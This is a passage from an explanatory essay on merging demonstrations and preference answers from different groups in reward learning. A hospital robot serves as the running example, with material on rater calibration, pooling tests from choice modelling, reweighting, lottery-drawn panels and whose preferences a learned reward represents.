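Here r is one reward model for everybody, the slope αⱼ measures how much rater j's scores change as r changes, and the offset βⱼ measures how high they are overall. (This β is not the consistency parameter.) With only a few ratings from each person, estimates of αⱼ and βⱼ would be unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the population average, and moves it further when the rater has supplied less information. Statisticians call this empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which gives the method its name.

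Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a data set of people's scores for language-model responses. Compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, the method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's score by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. On a set of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.66%. Predictions improved for 71.9% of the PRISM raters and got worse for 28.1%. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since correcting only these reduced the error by 7.46%. The method needs about five ratings per person before it helps. On a data set of ordinal preferences, the gain was only 0.47%.

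The accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person prefers didn't change, because multiplying by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes the order of two responses. If a nurse and a patient disagree about which run is better, this correction still misrepresents one of them. A negative slope could represent the disagreement, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one, and the shrinkage pulls such a slope back towards the average.

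Correcting for how people use a rating scale is also a different task from comparing their welfare. Suppose one patient scores the quiet run 90 and the noisy run 10, while another scores them 60 and 40. The first patient's slope is four times the second's. The noise may be four times as bad for the first patient, or the second may avoid extreme numbers, and the model fits equally well either way. Dividing out the slope before adding up the scores assumes that the whole difference comes from rating habits. Raj reports that on PRISM the differences in slope mostly reflect differences in people's values, not noise in their ratings, so dividing them out could remove the information a hospital wants.

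### Scales for a mixture of demonstrations and answers

A hybrid learner would have to fit a separate reward function to each group before using any of these scales. Per-rater calibration is the hardest to apply because it needs numerical scores, which neither steering nor choosing between two runs provides. Willingness to pay suits the answerers better than the demonstrators. A patient can attach an amount of money to a choice between two recordings, but a nurse's run along the corridor doesn't include an amount, so the hospital would have to ask her for one separately.

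Scaling rewards to equal range or equal variance needs no new kind of data. Dividing each person's fitted reward by its own range or standard deviation cancels β, so a steady nurse no longer appears to care more than a tired patient, provided that each chooses with the same consistency throughout. It also cancels any real difference in how much they care. Both methods require a reward for every run on the list, which demonstrations may not supply. If the learner gives each run its own reward and nobody demonstrates the slow one, the nurses' fitted reward for it falls without limit. Their range is then infinite, and rescaling would shrink the differences between their other rewards to zero. A formula based on features keeps the range finite, but the nurses' influence then depends on the rewards it predicts for runs they never made.

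I think a shared unit is the most promising of these for the ward, if the hospital can find something that both groups care about and that appears in both kinds of data. Collisions might work. In the earlier case, the fast run was really worth 0.5 more to the nurse and 1 less to the patient, but the learner inferred a gain of 2 and a loss of 0.5 because β was 4 for her and 0.5 for him. Suppose a collision has the same reward of −4 for both. The learner will infer −16 for the nurse and −2 for the patient. Her gain is then 2/16, or an eighth, of a collision, and his loss is 0.5/2, or a quarter, so the learner correctly favours the quiet run without knowing either person's β.

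The nurse's steering would have to reveal how bad she thinks a bump is, which it can't do if she misjudges how often bumps happen. The method also assumes that a bump is equally bad for the nurse and the patient. If it is twice as bad for the patient, who may be frail, the learner will infer −4 for him. His loss from the fast run will then shrink to an eighth of a bump, and the two runs will tie.

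## How can one tell whether two groups share a reward?

The hospital needs a common scale only if nurses and patients have different rewards. If they share a reward, it can pool their data without comparing one person's gains with another's. People can share a reward in two ways. They may have the same tastes, and so trade speed against quiet at the same rate. Or they may all judge the runs by one standard, such as the hospital's rules for safe driving, and sometimes make mistakes. In the second case, every disagreement is due to somebody's mistake, and pooling the data is the right way to correct it.

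### When disagreement is error

The classic argument for pooling judgments is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two runs is the correct choice, and that each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of picking it. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct judges falls roughly two standard deviations or more below average. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, and adding more judges of the same quality would bring that figure closer to 100%.

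If the nurses and patients on the ward shared a reward, there would be little reason to object to a joint fit. The twenty nurses would outweigh the five hundred patients, but this would hardly matter, because the nurses' choices would be better evidence about that same reward.

The theorem fails if the judges are usually wrong. When each of them is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. It also fails if the judges aren't independent. Suppose all 101 judges listen to the same recordings, and in one case out of ten a badly placed microphone makes the quieter run sound louder. Each judge is right 30% of the time in those cases and 63% of the time in the others, or 60% overall. The majority is right about 90% of the time, and a million judges would do no better, since they would all hear the same bad recording. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions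 where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries and many expert panels violate independence for this kind of reason.

Independence can also be hard to combine with good judgment. If the hospital gives all the patients the same careful briefing, each may judge better, but they will also share any mistakes in the briefing. In a 2016 review, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this tension between independence and competence fundamental.

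Above all, the question must have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes this as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. There is a correct answer to which of two runs came closer to hitting a bed, but patients may differ on which run they would rather have outside their door.

The ward's data can be evidence against a shared standard. In the earlier example, nurses picked the faster run 62% of the time and patients 38% of the time. If one of the runs is correct by a standard they share, one group is wrong more often than it is right, and with 1,000 choices from one group and 500 from the other, chance can't explain that. Either something misleads that whole group, such as recordings that exaggerate the noise of fast runs, or the groups are judging by different standards. Measurements may help decide which. If nurses and patients disagree about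 which run was louder, a decibel meter should settle it, but it can't show whether the extra noise was worth the time saved.

### Why annotators disagree

Research on language models gives some idea of how often disagreement is due to error. In MultiPref, a data set from 2024, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2, another data set, was 24%. They read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. In the MultiPref sample, the length of the responses played a part in 38% of the disagreements, and an unclear request in 20%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously,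 played a part in 14%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This seems right for disagreements about length, though they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. An unclear request can also divide people with identical tastes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) therefore separates ambiguity, which better instructions can remove, from subjectivity, which they can't. It also lists a problem of identity, where the wrong kind of annotator has answered. On our ward, that would include a nurse who fills in a questionnaire on a patient's behalf.

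Experts can disagree widely even when they share a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists with similar training and the same instructions to rate 360 responses from language models to invented messages about mental health. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. It was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40.

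The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Their differences were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters on a five-point scale. Interviews revealed coherent but conflicting approaches, such as putting safety first or emphasising keeping the patient engaged. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the study weakens the case for a shared labelling guide, since these experts followed the same guide and still didn't share a reward.

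It is less clear that they differed in taste. All three presumably wanted patients to recover but disagreed about what would help. That is a factual question, but nobody can settle it by reading a single response. Averaging the three scores doesn't settle it either, because the average may not correspond to any treatment that a psychiatrist would defend.

Some answers may express neither a taste nor a judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100. When one person rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs of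 similar prompts, though some of those prompts differed in ways that could justify different scores.

A hospital can't assume that errors from careless answers will cancel out and leave the average unchanged. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

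The hospital should at least find out how often people give the same answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons of language-model responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

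We can use the 68% as a baseline for agreement between people. If a person picks the better response with probability p each time, and there are no ties, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Two people with identical rewards and p = 0.8 would also agree with each other 68% of the time. So if a nurse and a patient agreed on 68% of such comparisons, this would be no evidence that they wanted different things.

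### The pooling test

Counting agreements is a crude method, and it doesn't work for comparing demonstrations with preference answers. Choice modelling, which economists and transport researchers use to predict what people will buy or how they will travel, offers a better one. Since about 1990, these researchers have combined records of real purchases and trips (revealed preferences) with survey answers about hypothetical ones (stated preferences). The records correspond to demonstrations, and the survey answers to preference answers.

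Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test in 1993. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, describe how researchers use it to decide whether they may pool the data. For the ward, with K features in the reward, it works like this:

1. Fit the demonstrations alone and the answers alone, and note the two log-likelihoods, L_D and L_A.
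2. Fit both together with the same K weights, but multiply all the weights by a positive number μ when predicting answers. Call the log-likelihood L_shared.
3. Calculate 2[(L_D + L_A) − L_shared]. If the weights really are shared, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, and a value too large for that distribution is evidence against sharing.
4. If the data pass, set μ = 1 and fit again to get L_equal. Compare 2[L_shared − L_equal] with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

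The scale parameter μ is the answerers' β divided by the demonstrators' β, so it is below 1 if the answers are noisier. The test has K − 1 degrees of freedom because the separate fits use 2K parameters in total and the shared fit uses K + 1.

Suppose the nurses answer 200 questions, each asking them to choose between two runs. In 100 of the questions, the runs are equally quiet but one is a point faster. In the other 100, the runs are equally fast but one is a point quieter. Patients answer the same questions, and the table shows two possible results.

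| | Nurses | Patients, case 1 | Patients, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faster run | 88 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Picked the quieter run | 73 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Weight on speed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight on quiet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Test of shared weights | | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Test of equal scale | | 10.1 | |

With one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 has less than a 5% chance of occurring if the assumption is true. In case 1 the patients' weights are half the nurses', but both groups value a point of speed twice as much as a point of quiet. The data pass the test of shared weights and fail the test of equal scale, so a learner can use one reward function if it gives the patients a lower β. In case 2 the patients value quiet twice as much as speed, so no value of μ can make the nurses' weights equal the patients'.

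The result also depends on the amount of data. With a quarter as many choices in the same proportions, the value in case 2 would be about 2, and the two groups would pass even though they want different things.

Passing the test means only that the groups make the same trade-offs. They may still differ in how strongly they care, because μ absorbs differences in strength of preference as well as in noise. The test also needs at least two features. If speed were the only one, we could match any positive weight for the nurses to any positive weight for the patients by adjusting μ, so we could detect a difference only if one group liked speed and the other disliked it.

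### Lakes and rivers in Alberta

*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) applied the test to recreation in southwestern Alberta. In a postal survey, 413 people each answered 16 questions, choosing between an invented lake or reservoir, an invented river or stream, and visiting neither. The descriptions covered features such as distance, water quality and fish size. People from the same sample had also reported their real trips in August 1991, which gave 730 usable trips to sites in the area.

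The two data sets seemed to reflect different preferences when Adamowicz and colleagues fitted them separately. An extra kilometre of travel lowered a site's reward by 0.028 in the model of real trips and by 0.007 in the model of survey answers. For residents of one zone, a plan to improve the rivers was worth $0.46 per trip in the first model and $4.29 in the second.

People's trips and answers no longer conflicted once their scales were allowed to differ. The test of shared weights gave a statistic of 0.003 with two degrees of freedom, where any value below about 6 passes. The test of equal scale gave 294.83 with one degree of freedom, a clear failure. Someone comparing the weights directly would have concluded that the trips and answers came from different tastes, when the difference seemed to lie in the scale.

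There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.003. Each model had more than a dozen coefficients, but a test with two degrees of freedom can check only two restrictions on them. The weights in the joint fit are also almost exactly 4.2 times the survey weights. This suggests that the trips determined little besides the scale, which is plausible given 730 trips and more than 6,000 survey answers.

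But later studies mostly agree with this one. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2000) reviews earlier comparisons of different sets of choices and reports that most found no evidence against common preferences after correcting for scale.

### Other ways to fail, and to pass

Conlon and colleagues got a different result in their own experiment, in which 909 people in the Netherlands rated eight yoghurts by giving the probability that they would buy each one, then made eight choices between yoghurts. A single set of preferences could not explain both the ratings and the choices, even with a flexible link between reward and rating. For example, price mattered about 20% more in the ratings. Yet the individual differences in preference behind the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with those behind the choices.

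The same people did both tasks in this experiment, so the difference must have come from the tasks. A hospital that got this result from nurses' runs and patients' answers would probably attribute it to a difference between the groups. The experiment also shows that two very similar sets of preferences can fail the test when the sample is large, so the hospital should also look at the size of the difference.

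Conlon and colleagues consider several explanations. People may focus on the most important feature when they choose, but consider more features when they rate. Or they may answer strategically, exaggerating how much they dislike high prices in the hope that the manufacturer will lower prices. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that patients whose answers are pooled have a similar incentive.

Helveston and colleagues checked the test on simulated shoppers whose true preferences they knew. They used a 10% significance level, so when the preferences are the same, the test should wrongly reject sharing about 10% of the time. It did so 11% of the time when each of 1,000 purchases came from a different set of products, but 81% of the time when all 1,000 came from one set. With only one set, every shopper faced the same unmeasured features, such as a car's styling, so the purchases were not independent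 evidence. A hospital where all the nurses steer along one corridor has the same problem and should collect runs in several corridors.

The test can also pass when both data sets give the wrong value. In another simulation, a hidden feature distorted the estimates from the purchases, and the survey setting distorted those from the answers by about the same amount in the same direction. The test rejected sharing only 12% of the time. Similarly, if nurses drive the robot fast because the corridors happen to be empty, and patients tolerate fast runs because the recordings are too quiet, the two groups' data may agree perfectly on a reward that makes the robot too loud.

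Several other things can make nurses and patients fail the test even if they want the same things:

| Cause | Example on the ward | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven skill | A nurse can control the robot's speed but can't steer it smoothly | She doesn't care about smoothness |
| Mistaken beliefs | A nurse thinks that fast runs rarely end in a bump | She doesn't mind bumps much |
| Hypothetical answers | A patient judges night-time noise from a recording at noon | He doesn't mind noise at night |
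| Different options | A nurse has never heard of the slow mode | She prefers medium to slow |
| Different counting rules | Demonstrations follow plurality and answers follow Borda | Steerers and answerers want different runs |

A nurse's skill affects the table only when it is uneven, because if she were equally clumsy at everything, all her weights would shrink together and μ would correct for it. How a question is asked can also matter a great deal. Conlon and colleagues cite a study by Boxall and others in which people's stated willingness to pay for an environmental change was more than 20 times what their choices in a survey implied.

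### Having the same people do both

Every effect in that table can occur in one person who both steers and answers. When nurses only steer and patients only answer, the learner can't separate these effects from a difference between the groups. To separate them, the hospital needs people who give both kinds of data.

Suppose we describe each group's behaviour in each task by a trade-off, the number of points of quiet that people would give up for one point of speed. This is the weight on speed divided by the weight on quiet, so β cancels out. The nurses' steering gives a trade-off of 4 and the patients' answers give 0.5. Three different explanations fit those two numbers:

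| Explanation | Nurses steer | Nurses answer | Patients steer | Patients answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the groups differ | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the tasks differ | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both differ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The usual data fill only the outer two columns, which are the same in every row. More runs from nurses and more answers from patients would make those columns more precise, but only the middle columns distinguish the rows. In the last row, the total difference is a factor of eight, with a factor of two due to the task and a factor of four due to the group.

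Statisticians call this a crossed design, because it combines every group with every task. The hospital could ask 40 nurses and 40 patients to do both tasks, with half of each group steering first in case one task influences the other. Everyone should learn about all the robot's modes before they start, and the recordings should cover the same range of runs as the steering. Repeating a few questions some days later would measure how often people give the same answer. Asking everyone how often they expect a fast run to end in a bump would also help the hospital correct for mistaken beliefs.

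The pooling test can then compare the nurses' steering with their own answers, and the nurses' answers with the patients'. If the nurses' answers match the patients' but not their own steering, the apparent conflict came from the difference between steering and answering. If the nurses' answers match their own steering but not the patients' answers, it came from the difference between the groups. Because each person's data are correlated, the analysis should treat people, not single choices, as the independent units.

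The hospital could instead assign half of each group at random to steering and half to answering. This would also fill all four columns, but chance differences between the halves would make the comparison less precise. Unlike Conlon and colleagues, the hospital also couldn't tell whether the people who stand out in one task stand out in the other.

Many patients will be too ill to steer a robot. The hospital can still compare the groups by having nurses do both tasks and comparing their answers with the patients' answers to the same questions. But it can't learn whether steering would change the patients' behaviour as much as it changes the nurses'.

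A crossed design doesn't show how people interpret the question. Asked which run is better, nurses may think of the whole ward while patients think of their own sleep. Both groups would answer consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks don't reveal such differences in interpretation. The hospital could instead ask everyone separately which run they would want outside their own door and which would be best for the ward. If nurses and patients disagree about their own doors but agree about the ward, they share a standard despite having different tastes, and the hospital can pool their answers about the ward.

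## Which population does the merged reward represent?

Even if the nurses and patients who took part share a standard for the ward, the robot will affect people who gave no data. These include patients who were too ill to answer, relatives who sleep beside the beds, and next month's patients. The target population is everyone whose preferences the learned reward should represent. The hospital has data from only part of this population, so it has to assume something about how the participants resemble the rest.

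### From a sample to a population

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrators and the answerers are each a random sample of the target population. People can then differ in any way, because both samples contain roughly the same mixture. Suppose the target population is the ward's 20 nurses, with θ = +1, and 500 patients, with θ = −1, and the hospital decides by lot who steers and who answers. On average, about 4% of each group will be nurses. Someone who steers still makes 50 choices and someone who answers makes one, but this no longer favours nurses or patients. In large samples the fit would give −0.92, as it did when every person counted once. Small samples are less reliable. If only 20 of the 520 people steer, there is a 45% chance that none of them is a nurse.

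Under random sampling, everyone on the ward has the same chance of contributing, and the merged reward is the single reward function that comes closest to describing the whole ward's choices. It still gives extra weight to people who choose steadily and depends on how people's views are counted in each kind of data.

The hospital could instead assume that among people who match on every trait it records, such as age and hours near the corridor, rewards have the same distribution whether those people steer, answer or do neither. Nurses and patients may still want quite different things on average, because their traits may differ. A merged fit that ignores the traits still returns +0.33, which describes an imaginary ward where two-thirds of the people are nurses. A fit that includes the traits can estimate how rewards depend on them, and the hospital can then calculate the average reward of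 any population whose traits it knows.

Hybrid reward learners make the much stronger assumption that everyone has the same reward. Under this assumption, the merged fit estimates that reward no matter who supplied the data, so data from twenty nurses could be used to estimate the reward of a whole country.

If people are sampled at random, or if everyone has the same reward, then people with the same recorded traits will have the same distribution of rewards whether they give demonstrations or answer preference questions. The assumption about recorded traits is therefore weaker than the other two, and so the easiest to defend.

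### Minivan buyers and survey takers

Marketing researchers often have to merge data from different people. Feit and Bradlow (2022), in *Fusion Modeling*, give the example of combining data on one group's media viewing with data on another group's purchases. In the case closest to the ward, some people make hypothetical choices in a survey and others buy real cars. The target population here is usually clear, because the analyst wants to predict the market. But Helveston and colleagues warn that the merged estimates may still come mostly from the survey, because researchers can design its questions to be informative.

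Earlier methods for merging such data assumed that average preferences were the same in both sources and that both samples came from the same population. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2010), in *Reality Check*, assumed only that the link from a person's characteristics to their preferences is the same. Models of this kind usually have the form

wᵢ = Γzᵢ + eᵢ,

where wᵢ lists person i's reward weights and zᵢ lists their traits. Γ is a table of numbers that converts traits into weights, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that person, with an average of zero. Each person then chooses by a softmax model with their own wᵢ. Both data sets share Γ, but their average weights can differ because their average traits differ.

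On the ward, let h be the number of hours a day that someone spends within earshot of the corridor, and suppose that on average θ = 1.4 − 0.2h. Nurses spend much of their shift elsewhere, so they average 2 hours and θ = +1. Patients average 12 hours and θ = −1. A method that required equal averages would have to treat this gap as an error in one of the sources. If both groups share the same link between h and θ, the sources don't conflict, because a nurse who spent 12 hours a day near the corridor would, on average, want quiet as much as the patients do. The hospital could also predict that people on a rehabilitation ward, who average 8 hours, would average θ = −0.2, without asking them.

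The two sources don't need to cover the same traits. Feit and colleagues include a statistical model of the traits, so they can treat a trait recorded in only one source as missing data in the other. A hospital could use this method if its staff survey included a question about hearing but its patient survey didn't.

They tested the method on survey and market data about minivans. It predicted held-out market choices better than a model fitted only to the survey data, and better than a model without demographic variables. The second result is more useful for the ward because it suggests that demographic traits accounted for some of the difference between survey takers and buyers. But they could run this check only because they had real purchases to predict. If no patient ever steers the robot, the hospital will have no pat
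ients' runs to hold out for a similar check.

The method also needs traits that explain the systematic differences between the samples. Suppose part of the patients' dislike of noise comes from pain, which nobody recorded. The true link is θ = 1.3 − 0.15h, minus another 0.5 for anyone in pain. θ is still +1 for a nurse with 2 hours and −1 for a patient in pain with 12 hours, so if hours vary little within each group, the learner will fit the old formula and attribute the whole difference to hours. It will then predict −1 for a healthy relative who sits by a bed for 12 hours a day, but the correct value is −0.5.

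Recording each person's role wouldn't solve this. On the ward every nurse steers and every patient answers, so a separate coefficient for nurses would combine the effect of pain with the effect of steering. If no nurse spent more than 4 hours near the corridor and no patient spent fewer than 8, the hospital would also never see a nurse and a patient with the same h, and the shared link would depend on assuming a straight line between 4 and 8 hours.

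Economists who study whole markets rely on similar assumptions. According to *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes assumed in 1995 that the distribution of tastes among people with given incomes and demographics is the same in every market and period. This may be reasonable for two years of car sales, but it is harder to accept for nurses and patients, who are on the ward for such different reasons.

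### Who supplied the data for language models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply both the demonstrations and the preference answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the preference answers about 33,000. Because one team supplied both, there was no division like the one between nurses and patients. But the team wasn't a random sample of any larger population, since OpenAI selected people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different demographic groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful responses.

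Ouyang and colleagues checked whether other people shared the team's preferences. When they fitted reward models to four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted the remaining labellers' preferences correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers in the training data. They also hired contractors from the same companies without giving them the screening test, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. This is fairly good evidence that the reward represents the kind of contractor those companies supply, but not that it represents OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts but none of the demonstrations or preference answers.

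The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but people with identical rewards could agree just as often if they sometimes made mistakes. The labellers' job was also to infer what the customer had intended, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who sees only the prompt may misjudge this. They describe InstructGPT as following "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and OpenAI's researchers.

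During training, OpenAI asked its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. So even data from one team can reflect two different rewards if the instructions change.

Later developers have disclosed less about the people involved. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six series of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the documents described the form of the preference data, but gave few details of how the company chose and trained its annotators or how their backgrounds might have affected the answers. Chalkidis criticises recent documents especially for not disclosing how companies collected human feedback. None of the survey's ten questions about each series covered whether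 the people who wrote the demonstrations also compared the responses. Developers have also moved towards data generated by models, which makes it even harder to tell whose preferences the data reflect.

Academic papers have a similar gap. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The extraction agreed with a carefully checked sample about as well as human readers agreed with each other. Papers often reported how annotators were recruited and how much material they had labelled, but often left out their language proficiency and social background. Reporting improved over the period, but without a record of annotators' traits, nobody can later test whether those traits explain a disagreement, or correct for a group that the data underrepresent.

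### Reweighting and its limits

When the traits are available, the standard correction is to give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are over 70, but only 100 of the 500 who answered are. Each of those 100 then gets a weight of 2.5, which is 50% divided by 20%.

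| Age | Share of target population | Share of answerers | Weight | Picked the quieter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 70% |
| 70 or under | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 50% |

Weighting the answers raises the quieter run's share of the choices from 54% to 60%, the share it would get if half the people answering had been over 70. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the learner applies the weights by multiplying the log-probability of each answer by the weight of the person who gave it. With d = 0.5 and β = 1 as before, this moves θ from −0.32 to −0.81.

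This correction makes the result depend heavily on 100 people, and the 500 weighted answers are only about as precise as 320 unweighted ones. It also relies on the assumption about recorded traits. If the over-70s who answered were unusually healthy, counting each of them two and a half times leaves the sickest patients no better represented than before.

A hybrid learner would have to reweight both the demonstrations and the preference answers. Reweighting can't make the demonstrations represent people over 70, because the nurses' runs come from twenty people of working age. The weight for demonstrators over 70 would be their 50% share of the population divided by their 0% share of the sample, which is undefined.

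Increasing the weight of the patients' answers can make up for this only where the answers contain relevant evidence. They contain evidence about pace, so the hospital can move the merged reward towards quiet by counting them more heavily. But suppose that all the patients' recordings show a straight corridor. No run then includes a corner, so the feature difference d for cornering is zero in every pair. The Fisher information about cornering is therefore also zero, and multiplying the answers by 25 or 25,000 leaves it at zero. The robot will corner as the nurses prefer, even if older patients with walking frames would want it to take a wider path.

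The hospital could use the nurses' data and a shared link to predict how an 80-year-old patient would steer, but it would be extrapolating to ages at which nobody had steered. To test the prediction, it would have to recruit some older people to steer, or film some corners and ask patients about them.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Another way to correct an unbalanced sample is to select a balanced panel from it. From the 500 patients, the hospital could draw 25 of the 100 who are over 70 and 25 of the 400 who aren't. An older patient then has a 1 in 4 chance of selection and a younger one a 1 in 16 chance. These chances have the same four-to-one ratio as the weights of 2.5 and 0.625. So the hospital could either train its robot on the panel's answers or keep all 500 people and weight each by their chance of selection.

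*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared these two approaches. (Sortition means selection by lottery, as for a jury or a citizens' assembly.) The study used PRISM's scores for language-model responses because few other public preference data sets record as much about their raters. The panel had to resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. With seven traits, simple division no longer gives each person's chance of selection. Sana and colleagues instead used an algorithm that finds the lottery over suitable panels that makes the smallest chance any person has of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

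They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters, the largest panel that could satisfy the quotas. They then trained copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model directly on preference answers from different sets of raters. They compared these models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table lists the models from best to worst.

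| Training data | Raters | Pairs of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat it in 52.0%. Smaller models with one and three billion parameters ranked in the same order. So the choice of raters can change how a model behaves, even when they all come from the same pool.

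It is much less clear that better representation caused the improvement. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting by chance of selection gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery might draw. If representation were the main cause, the weighted model should have done about as well as the model trained with the panel. But most of the gain appeared only with the panel, which may have been a lucky draw.

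Apart from the untrained model, the models trained on smaller data sets also ranked higher. All the training runs had the same number of steps, so the panel's pairs came up about twenty times each and the full set's only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model and the US model for fewer steps, so that these two changed about as much as the others, and the order stayed the same. A more direct check would be to train a model on a panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas, but none of the five models was trained that way. The small gain from weighting could come from the weights themselves or from averaging each rater's answers first, so that nobody counts for more by answering more often. Only the weighted objective does this averaging.

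The panel also represents its target population less closely than the quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were in Britain, so a retired British Protestant could fill a place meant for an American one. This again relies on the assumption about recorded traits, in this case that country makes no difference once the seven traits match. The quotas also apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could contain the right number of older people and the right number of Catholics but hardly any older Catholics. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

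This experiment involved no demonstrations, because the Llama models had not yet been supervised fine-tuned. When a method combines demonstrations with preference answers, a balanced panel of answerers would correct only the preference half of the data. Even if the hospital chose the fairest possible panel of patients, its robot could still drive the way twenty nurses taught it.

### Who ought to count

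Statistics can show how well a sample matches a target population, but the hospital has to choose the target. It could choose the robot's users, the staff who send it on errands. They know what they need from it and will stop using it if it is too slow. But they don't sleep beside the corridor, so a reward based on users alone would leave out most of the robot's downsides. The same can happen with a language model when its user asks for something that would hurt somebody else.

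A better target is everyone the robot affects, though this still leaves open how to count them. Suppose the 500 patients are one year's admissions to 25 beds that are always full. If we count people, patients make up 96% of the ward and θ is −0.92. If we count days on the ward, the patients contribute 9,125 and the twenty nurses, at 220 shifts each, contribute 4,400 in total. The patients' share then falls to about two-thirds, and θ rises to about −0.3. Counting days seems fairer for a daily nuisance, but counting people seems fairer for a rare accident that could ruin someone's life.

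Experts' answers deserve extra weight on questions of fact. A sleep researcher knows more than most patients about how much noise wakes people, and a safety engineer knows how fast the robot can safely go near a bed. Neither knows how much sleep a faster delivery is worth to other people. If the hospital puts their answers into the same reward as everyone else's, their knowledge and their tastes both influence the result. It would be better to give patients the experts' findings before asking them to choose.

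The general public also has a claim, since it may pay for the hospital and anyone may become a patient. People who have never spent a night on a ward may misjudge what it is like, but a panel drawn by lottery could visit one first. For language models with users worldwide, it is hard to say which public should count. Chalkidis finds that it is often unclear who had the authority to choose such models' aims, and that developers usually choose them themselves, with little or no discussion. Even after a population is well chosen, combining its members' preferences requires an explicit voting or welfare rule.

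Demonstrators, by contrast, are usually chosen because they can do the task. This makes sense if everyone agrees on the result and only some people can produce it. But a nurse's run along the corridor reflects both how well she steers and how much she values speed, and a reward learner can't easily separate the two. Her skill even increases the influence of her values, because the extra weight her demonstrations get for steadier driving also applies to her preference for speed. If the nurses who enjoy driving fast have also practised most, choosing the best drivers will make the robot faster than the average nurse would want.

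Demonstrators chosen for skill express their own values unless they are deliberately acting for someone else. OpenAI asked its labellers to act for its customers by inferring what the customers intended. There is nothing wrong with this in principle, since a good lawyer can represent a client without sharing the client's tastes. But the customers could not correct or replace the labellers, as a client can with a lawyer.

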